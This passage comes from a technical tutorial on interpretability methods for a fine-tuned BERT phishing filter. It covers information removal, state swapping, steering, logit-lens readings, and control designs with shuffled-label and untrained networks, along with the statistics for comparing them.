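| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With the original method, random removal hurt BERT's predictions more than targeted removal in two of the three tests, so those two tests can't show whether BERT uses the property. With mean projection, random removal hurt predictions very little and targeted removal hurt them moderately. LEACE, the other gentle method, is designed to erase all linear information about a property, and it caused even smaller drops, of 4 to 23 points. BERT seems to use parts of speech and grammatical relations to predict words, but much less than the original drops of 32 to 87 points suggest.

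Another side effect of projection is that it sets the component along w to zero, which may be an abnormal value. If that component lies between 8 and 12 for every email, an email with a value of 0 is unlike any the filter has processed, and the classification may change only for that reason. Setting the component to its average of 10 would remove the differences between emails without creating such an unusual state.

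All these methods remove only what a linear classifier can find. Later layers may rebuild a property from other positions or from information that remains encoded nonlinearly. Elazar and colleagues sometimes found that a probe on a later layer did better after the removal than before.

### Grammatical number in BERT

Lasri and colleagues reduced several of these problems by choosing a task that BERT can't do without the property. They used Wikipedia sentences in which the verb has to agree with its subject, masked the verb, and checked whether BERT gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one. They then removed grammatical number from either the subject noun or the masked verb, at a single layer each time.

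Removal at the noun reduced agreement accuracy only up to layer 8, while removal at the mask reduced it only from about layer 9. The researchers conclude that the information moves from the noun to the verb's position between layers 3 and 8. Blocking the mask's direct attention to the noun lowered accuracy by about 10 points at most. Blocking attention to the noun from every position lowered it by up to about 40 points, which means much of the information must travel through other words.

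Their linear probes could recover number almost perfectly from the noun's state in every layer, including those after layer 8, where removing it no longer affected agreement. In those later layers, the noun's state still contains readable information that the model has stopped using for this task.

A probe could recover grammatical number at the mask by about layer 7, yet removing it there did not harm agreement. BERT may still use the number stored at the mask, because later layers could recover it from the rest of the sentence. Removal damaged agreement only when later layers failed to restore what was lost. A removal test that has no effect at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, unless the investigator has also tried later layers and other positions.

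The study also found that BERT stores number differently for nouns and verbs. Removing directions learned from verbs did no harm at nouns, and removing directions learned from nouns did no harm at masked verbs. These results also serve as a control, because removal that simply damaged the states should have done harm in both cases.

The phishing investigator reads "scam" at a mask, but the filter's decision comes from the classification position. If BERT stores even a distinction as simple as singular and plural along different directions for different kinds of word, she can't assume that a direction she found at the mask represents the same thing at the classification position.

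### Swapping a state between two inputs

Removing information tests whether the model needs it, while swapping a hidden state tests whether that state is enough to change the output in a particular way. Predicting a particular change is more demanding than predicting that the output will get worse. *PatchLens* describes the swap as three runs. The model processes a source text, then a similar target text, then the target again with one hidden state replaced by the corresponding state from the source. If the output shifts towards the source's output, the state was sufficient to cause the shift in that context.

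Geiger and colleagues explain the logic with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first adds x and y, stores the sum at some location, and then adds z. To test this, researchers can run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the state at that location with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the output instead changed from the normal 6 to some other number, such as 9, that would count against the hypothesis, although it would still show that the location affects the output.

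They then applied the method to a fine-tuned BERT classifier, which makes this the closest precedent for the phishing filter. The classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 88.5% of a difficult artificial test whose labels come from a known chain of logical steps. For each swap, the researchers used the chain to work out which class should result and compared that with BERT's answer. BERT partly followed the logical structure, while an older type of network that scored 46% on the task did not.

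An earlier study, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), did the same for the relation between two words in a pair of sentences. Its hypothesis predicted, for instance, that a swap would change the output from "entailment" to "neutral". The researchers tried a random sample of swaps at 36 combinations of layer and position, chose the most promising combination, and then searched for groups of examples in which BERT behaved as predicted. They found four large groups. Such searches tend to make a hypothesis look better supported than it is, so anyone using one should confirm the result on new examples.

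Swapping in a state from another input transfers everything that state contains, which may include more than the concept being tested. *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023) addresses this problem in a model that fills in masked tokens on boards containing objects. Replacing the part of a state that represents object A with the part for object B from another board could also carry over the identity of a particular token, so the researchers repeated the test with a prototype state for object B.

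The risk is greater with emails because two messages usually differ in length, sender and subject as well as honesty. Geiger and colleagues' dataset pads its sentences so that corresponding words always occupy the same positions, but real emails aren't aligned this way. The investigator would do best to write her own pairs, such as two bank notices that differ only in whether they tell the customer to type a password into a form or call the number on the card.

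She should also avoid swaps whose outcome is certain. If she replaces the whole final state at the classification position, the filter will give the source email's score, because the score depends only on that state. The swap becomes informative at earlier layers, or when she replaces only one direction in the state. She should not limit her swaps to meaningful words either. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) swapped states in RoBERTa layer by layer between paired sentences, and also measured the effect of swaps at full stops and special tokens, since these can hold information about the rest of the text.

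### Adding a direction

The third test is known as *steering*. The investigator averages the states for inputs with some property, subtracts the average for inputs without it, and adds a multiple of the difference to a new state:

h′ = h + α · (average with the property − average without it)

If the model uses the direction, a positive α should shift the output the way the property would, and a negative α should shift it the other way. The strength of the push, set by α, is the main source of error, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output. The investigator therefore needs random vectors of the same length as a control. Steering also shows only that the model can respond to a direction, and ordinary emails might hardly vary along it.

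Steering can look successful without affecting the model's behaviour. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) steered the hidden states of BERT, DeBERTa and many decoders from one grammatical form to another, for example from the past tense to the "-ing" form. Moderate pushes usually worked, but the researchers judged success with a linear classifier they had trained on the model's hidden states. The difference between two groups' average hidden states generally points across the boundary of a classifier trained to separate those groups, so steering along it could pass this test even if the model never used the distinction.

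### Evidence that vocabulary readings predict effects

Readings in words are sometimes more closely tied to what a model does. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested whether the logit lens could predict which concepts can be steered. For 24 pairs of possible answers, such as two continents, Billa measured how often the lens ranked the correct next word first at each layer. Billa then steered the model by adding the difference between the average states for the two answers, and recorded the change in the target word's probability.

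Across five models, a concept's best lens accuracy correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the direction for a continent raised the target's probability by 0.77, while adding directions for odd and even number concepts, which the lens could hardly read, usually changed it by less than 0.01. In Gemma 2 2B, a trained probe separated the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. In these experiments, the lens, which reads out words without training, was a much better guide than the trained probe to whether the model used a concept.

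This is because the lens and the model's output share a matrix. If the last steps of the network are roughly linear, adding a vector d changes the scores by about as much as the output matrix assigns to d alone. Lens accuracy indicates whether the concept lines up with that matrix. A tuned lens reads more from early layers but was a worse guide to where to steer. It found the best layer for one of five kinds of task, while the plain lens found the best or nearly the best layer for four.

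Concepts that the lens can't read at all mostly can't be steered either, and including them inflates the correlation by widening the range of values. Without them, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two smaller models, though it stayed at 0.84 or higher in three others. Readability and steerability also both increase with depth, but the correlation across layers was still 0.51 after Billa allowed for this. For some concepts, the lens was a poor guide to steering. It was right half the time about gender, but steering towards "she" raised the word's probability by only 0.012, partly because it was already likely.

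Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used the logit lens to list the 20 words that score highest for each sparse autoencoder feature in two Gemma 2 models. They distinguished *input features*, which respond to the listed words in the text, from *output features*, which make the model produce them. Features seldom scored high as both. One input feature had "primary" at the top of its list. Steering weakly with it changed nothing, and steering strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with an output feature for "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

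To find output features, the researchers amplified each feature once on a neutral prompt and measured whether its listed words became more probable. Selecting features this way gave steering scores two to three times those that other researchers had reported for sparse autoencoders. Selection explains only part of that improvement, because their scores were already higher without it. It raised them from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. This small causal test of the listed words predicted success where readability could not, since the word list for "primary" was just as readable as the one for "hair".

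Other directions steer a model without being readable. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, average differences taken from prompts that demonstrate a task by example. Steering was at least as accurate as the logit lens for every task and model, and up to 91 percentage points more accurate, although Nadaf had expected it to fail wherever the lens read nothing. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, but the answers became readable only at layers 28 to 32. A learned correction to the lens closed only one of 14 gaps between steering and the lens. In 3 of 72 combinations, the answer was readable with the lens but steering failed.

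This seems to contradict Billa, who found no effect from steering early layers, but the type of vector may explain the difference. Billa's vectors stood for a particular answer, so they had to line up with the output matrix. A function vector stands for a task that later layers still have to carry out, so it need not resemble any word of the answer. Both results fit the view that a readable word is a fair sign of influence on the next word, but that an unreadable direction may influence it just as much.

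All three studies concern decoders and measure the effect on the words the model predicts. Those words are the model's actual output, and they come from the same matrix as the reading. A phishing filter's output is not a predicted word and does not come from that matrix.

### The outcome to measure

To test whether the filter uses a direction, the investigator has to measure how removing it affects the filter's class score. Suppose the investigator removes the direction behind "scam" from the state at the mask, and the borrowed head then predicts "letter". The head computes its words from that state, so this change would happen even if the filter did not use the direction. Elazar and colleagues could measure word prediction because they studied BERT before fine-tuning, when its task was predicting words.

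The filter also lacks the shared matrix that made the lens a good predictor in Billa's study. Ignoring BERT's extra pooling step, adding a vector d to the final state at the classification position changes the filter's score by w · d, where w is now the classifier's weight vector. The borrowed head instead compares d with word embeddings. Training did not require these two comparisons to agree, so even a direction that the head reads as punctuation may reverse the filter's score.

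She should record the score before the logistic function converts it into a probability. An intervention that lowers the score from 7 to 4 lowers the probability of phishing only from 99.9% to 98.2%, so a substantial effect looks negligible. Counting how many emails change class would miss this effect completely.

The choice of direction can also decide the result in advance. If the direction comes from a probe trained on the filter's own two labels, removing it will almost certainly lower the score, but she learns only that the filter uses whatever separates its two classes. A direction for a narrower idea, such as a sender pretending to be a bank, makes a better test if her examples include honest emails that mention banks and frauds that don't. As before, she has to make the change in the email without the added phrase.

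## Comparisons that separate the explanations

Neutral inputs measure what the phrase adds, refitted heads show whether the filter kept information that the old head can't decode, and causal tests show whether the filter uses that information. None of these methods shows how much of the "scam" prediction comes from pretraining, the company's training or the head. To find that out, the investigator has to change the body and the head one at a time and run the same emails through every combination.

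### Four bodies and two heads

She needs four bodies with the same architecture:

- the base model
- the company's filter
- a copy of the base model tuned on the company's emails with their labels shuffled (the shuffled copy)
- an untrained network with random weights

She reads each body once with the base model's head and once with a refitted head, which makes eight cells. The refitted heads should all start from the same weights and train on the same text for the same number of steps. The base model needs a refitted head too, because otherwise she would be comparing a refitted head on one body with the original head on another.

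Each pair matches a phishing email with an ordinary one of similar length, sender and vocabulary. With 200 pairs that the company did not train on, three phrases and eight cells, she gets 9,600 readings, plus those from the neutral inputs. The neutral text should be about as long as the emails. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) argues for such a control in studies of longer prompts, where either the length or the content of the added text could otherwise explain a change in hidden states.

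To make the shuffled copy, she randomly shuffles the labels among the training emails and keeps everything else the same, including the learning rate and the number of steps. The network still processes every email and its weights still change, but the labels no longer indicate which emails are phishing. If the two classes are equally common, its accuracy on new emails should be about 50%. This step requires the company's training data, so an outsider who has only the finished filter can't do it.

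The untrained network and the shuffled copy both have precedents in work on feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two checks that Adebayo and colleagues proposed: giving the model random weights, and training it on permuted labels. The attribution should change in both cases. If it stays the same with random weights, it isn't explaining the model. A method needs to pass both checks, but it can pass them and still be uninformative.

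Shuffling a probe's labels is a different control from shuffling the labels used in fine-tuning. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91 for a three-way probe trained on 13 language models. With shuffled probe labels, the average fell to 0.332, which is chance. This shows that the probe's success depended on meaningful labels, but it doesn't show how the models acquired the information. Testing that requires shuffling the fine-tuning labels.

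Each comparison removes one explanation if it gives the result in the middle column:

| Comparison | Result | Explanation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and matched ordinary emails, same cell | Scores differ | The phrase or the head favours "scam" whatever the email |
| Several phrases, same cell | Scores agree | One phrase happened to suit the word |
| Filter and base model, same kind of head | Filter separates better | The base model already separated the emails this well |
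| Filter and shuffled copy, same kind of head | Filter separates better | Any training on these emails would have had this effect |
| Borrowed and refitted heads, same body | Readings agree | The old head no longer fits |
| Base model and untrained network, refitted heads | Base model separates better | A new head needs only traces of the email's words |

The untrained network with the borrowed head is mainly a check on the software. If this network predicts sensible words, she has probably loaded the wrong weights.

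### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The scores are the log-odds of "scam" over "receipt" at the mask, computed with the base model's head and averaged over the 200 emails of each kind.

| Body | Phishing | Ordinary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.1 | −0.4 | 2.5 |
| Filter | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Shuffled copy | 2.8 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

For phishing emails, the filter's score of 3.0 means that "scam" is about 20 times as probable as "receipt", compared with about 8 times in the base model. The company's training therefore seems to have more than doubled the filter's preference for "scam" in these emails. The score rose by 0.9 for phishing emails but also by 0.6 for ordinary ones, so the gap between them grew by only 0.3. Training on shuffled labels widened the gap by 0.2, which leaves 0.1 attributable to the true labels.

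The base model accounts for 2.5 of the filter's gap of 2.8. These readings therefore support the claim that the base model associates such emails with "scam", but hardly support the claim that fine-tuning added the information.

The filter may still have learned something even though the remainder is small. Suppose the filter classifies 98% of new emails correctly and the shuffled copy 50%. Then the network clearly learned something from the true labels. But those labels don't connect phishing with the word "scam", so what it learned may be in a part of the representation that the old head doesn't use, as in the first two-number example.

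Another possibility is that most of the learning took place in the classifier's weights and the encoder hardly changed. Gawin (2025), in *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, fine-tuned BERT to sort pairs of concepts by their relation, for example whether one is a part of the other. A simple classifier on the base model's frozen vectors was right for 79% of new pairs, compared with 90% for the fine-tuned model. By that measure fine-tuning added little, but it greatly changed how the vectors were arranged, since pairs with the same relation grouped together only after fine-tuning.

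Comparing the filter's body with the base model and the shuffled copy, each with a refitted head, would settle the question. If the gaps were 4.1 for the filter, 2.6 for the base model and 2.7 for the shuffled copy, training on the true labels would have added information that the old head could not decode. If the filter's gap were only 2.8, she would have no sign of new information at the mask that a masked-token head could use to predict these two words. The filter could still have learned something at the classification position, but she would need a linear probe on each body to find out.

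#### What shuffled labels do to the body

The comparison with the shuffled copy assumes that real and shuffled labels change the body about equally, apart from what the real labels teach, which may be wrong. *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* (2022) reports that fine-tuning image classifiers on more random labels changed their representations more. If encoders behave the same way, the shuffled copy has changed more than the filter, and its gap of 2.7 may overestimate or underestimate the effect of training without useful labels.

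She could save the shuffled copy at intervals and use the version whose hidden states have moved about as far from the base model's as the filter's have. To see how much familiarity with the text alone contributes, she could also drop the labels and continue masked-word training on the same emails as another control. *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language* (2019) used this kind of control, continuing BERT's original training on book text alongside the versions tuned on other tasks.

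### Why two bodies may not share a scale

Subtracting 2.5 from 2.8 assumes that a point of log-odds means the same in both bodies, but fine-tuning can make all of the head's predictions sharper or flatter. The normalisation in BERT's head keeps the overall size of the vector roughly steady, but the share of it that distinguishes one word from another can still change. Multiplying every base-model score by 1.12 and adding 0.65 gives averages of 3.0 and 0.2, the same as the filter's, without adding any information about the emails.

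Such differences between bodies can be large. Wallat and colleagues' entity recogniser predicted masked words much worse than base BERT, even with a refitted head. Dividing each score by a body's general skill at predicting words would not solve the problem, because that skill can fall while particular predictions improve. In another experiment, Wallat and colleagues trained BERT directly on the test's facts. After ten passes, its accuracy on the Wikidata facts had risen from 29% to 87%, but its loss on ordinary text had risen from 2.1 to 5.4.

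Comparing ranks avoids the problem of scale. She can measure how often a randomly chosen phishing email scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change this percentage. But the percentage stops being useful when it is close to 100% for both bodies.

A standardised gap keeps more detail. It divides the gap by the spread of scores among emails of the same kind:

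standardised gap = (average for phishing − average for ordinary) / standard deviation within each kind

Suppose the standard deviation is 1.0 in the base model and 1.4 in the filter. The standardised gaps are then 2.5 and 2.0, so the filter separates the emails less cleanly even though its raw gap is larger. If the scores follow bell curves, a phishing email scores higher than an ordinary one 96% of the time in the base model and 92% of the time in the filter. Stretching all the scores by 12% would have changed neither the standardised gap nor this percentage.

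A comparison is more convincing when it holds on several scales. *Comparing Text Representations* (2021) measured how much better text representations fit real labels than random labels, and expressed the difference both as a ratio and in standard deviations. On both scales, fine-tuning more than doubled the difference found with pretrained representations.

She can also compare "scam" and "receipt" with other words. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested probes for word categories against sets of random tokens with similar frequency, length and vector size. She could match random word pairs to "scam" and "receipt" in the same way, keep the pairs that separated the emails about as well in the base model, and measure how much their gaps grew after fine-tuning. If those gaps also typically grew by 0.3, the increase for "scam" and "receipt" needs no special explanation.

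#### Variation between training runs

Fine-tuning starts from random classifier weights and presents the emails in random order, so two runs on the same data give different bodies. *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language* used eight runs for each of its main tasks. Suppose the investigator does five of each kind and gets these gaps, again invented:

- true labels: 2.4, 2.6, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2
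- shuffled labels: 2.3, 2.5, 2.7, 2.9 and 3.1

The averages still differ by 0.1, but the 95% interval for the difference is about −0.4 to 0.6. The data are compatible with the true labels having no effect, and also with an effect twice the total gain over the base model. To narrow the interval to 0.1 on either side, she would need nearly 80 runs of each kind.

These intervals describe what the company's training procedure usually does, but the filter in its mail system comes from a single run. To describe how well that filter separates emails, she needs an interval over emails, which she can get by repeatedly resampling the pairs. She still can't attribute the difference between the filter and one shuffled copy to the labels without knowing how much such runs vary.

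### What an untrained network can produce

An untrained network is worth including even though it has learned nothing about fraud. Its random weights still give each word its own vector, and its attention still mixes the email's words into the mask's hidden state. A refitted head might learn to associate certain mixtures with "scam".

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared pretrained BERT with 100 copies that had random weights. The researchers trained linear probes on each network's averaged hidden states to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the pretrained model did much better than random guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of the pretrained model were statistically distinguishable from the random networks.

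This result doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. The test used only 1,000 sentences, and the pretrained model's advantage tended to increase in the later layers. According to the paper, much of the part-of-speech information is already available from the token embeddings and survives random layers. In the phishing case, words such as "password" might therefore produce a sizable gap without any learned computation, and an investigator who compared the filter only with guessing would credit the filter for that gap.

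The paper also gives a formula for the comparison. If k of B control networks score at least as high as the model under study, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 is just enough for the usual 5% threshold. The formula also applies to shuffled copies, so if 8 of 20 had a gap of at least 2.8, p would be 9/21, or about 0.43.

#### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

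The best-known recent result of this kind concerns sparse autoencoders, which Nadipalli used to study fine-tuned BERT. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomly weighted versions of them. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, and the researchers scored how well the explanation predicted which tokens activated the feature.

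In many settings, the random transformers scored about as well as the trained ones. The researchers also ran a control in which they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and scores fell to near chance. A consistent vector for each token may therefore be enough to make features look interpretable. The difference between trained and random networks was clearer in the smaller models, which are closer to BERT in size.

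Features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues stress that autoencoders may still capture more from trained models, and that their criticism concerns the average scores. Similarly, the investigator might find the same gap in an untrained network and in the filter, but rewording the emails might remove it only in the untrained network.

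The results also depended on how the researchers randomised the weights. Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the weights from before training did. Heap and colleagues suspect this was because training changes the size of the weights. The investigator should therefore give her untrained network weights of the same size as the filter's, or she could mistake a difference in scale for a difference in knowledge.

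#### Random parts in the reading method

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and restricted the autoencoder instead, fixing some of its weights at random values or holding them close to their random starting point. These restricted versions scored almost as well as fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and concept detection (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Even a good score on a causal test therefore does not guarantee that a method has found the model's own features. In artificial data with known features, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

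Both studies used decoders and sparse autoencoders, so their figures do not apply to BERT's head, but they show that the untrained control needs the same steps as the real reading, including training a new head. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) used a simpler control, comparing BERT's vectors with random numbers of the same spread. This control is too easy to beat because random numbers contain no information about the text, while even an untrained network preserves information about its words. Zhong and colleagues randomised BERT's input embeddings but kept its trained layers, and their trained prompts still elicited some correct facts.

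An investigator who judges lists of top words by eye also needs a control for her judgement. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a language model tried to identify the answer to a question from the words decoded from DeepSeek V3's hidden states. In one test its first choice was right 74.6% of the time, but only 0.6% when the researchers gave it the list from another question. With emails, the investigator could swap lists between messages without telling the person who classifies them. That person would still be right about half the time because there are only two classes.

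### The closest published studies

No published study of an encoder appears to have used the full design. Wallat and colleagues came closest by refitting the heads, but they did not include encoder bodies that were untrained or tuned on shuffled labels. Zhong and colleagues compared masked predictions from pretrained and random versions of BERT, but did not study versions tuned for another task. Gawin compared base and tuned models and included a shuffled-label control, but used vectors from the classification position instead of predicted words.

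The design leaves out a network with no pretraining, which learns only from the task. *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models* (2021) fine-tuned both pretrained and randomly initialised BERT models on scrambled text. They performed about equally well at labelling the words in a sequence, which suggests that pretraining contributed little. Training a randomly initialised network on the company's emails would likewise show how much a model can learn from the emails alone.

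Together, these studies fill many of the cells, but they use different tasks and measures, so an investigator can't subtract one study's result from another's.

### Which claim each pattern supports

The four claims about the phishing filter can't be ranked so that each one implies those below it. For example, a filter can use information that it inherited from the base model, in which case the claim about use is true and the claim about fine-tuning is false. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a course text on interpretability, also points out that information can be readable from a model that doesn't use it, and that a model can use information that a reading method misses.

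In the table, "separates" means that "scam" scores higher for phishing emails than for matched ordinary ones, across several phrases and by more than chance would explain. Comparisons between bodies use ranks or standardised gaps.

| Pattern of results | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|
| No body separates the emails with either head | None of the four |
| The base model separates them with its own head, but an untrained network with a refitted head does equally well | The base model associates such text with "scam" |
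| The base model separates them, but the filter does not with either head | The base model associates such text with "scam" |
| The base model, shuffled copy and filter separate them equally well, and better than the untrained network | The hidden state at the mask contains information about phishing |
| The filter does better than the base model, but the shuffled copy does as well as the filter | The hidden state at the mask contains information about phishing |
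| The filter does better than both with the borrowed head, but not with refitted heads | The hidden state at the mask contains information about phishing |
| The filter does better than both with refitted heads, by more than training runs vary | Fine-tuning put information about phishing there |
| The filter separates them, and changing the same information in emails without the phrase shifts its class score as predicted, while random changes do not | The classifier uses the information |
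| An intervention shifts the class score, but no head separates the emails | None of the four, although the filter uses something that the words do not show |
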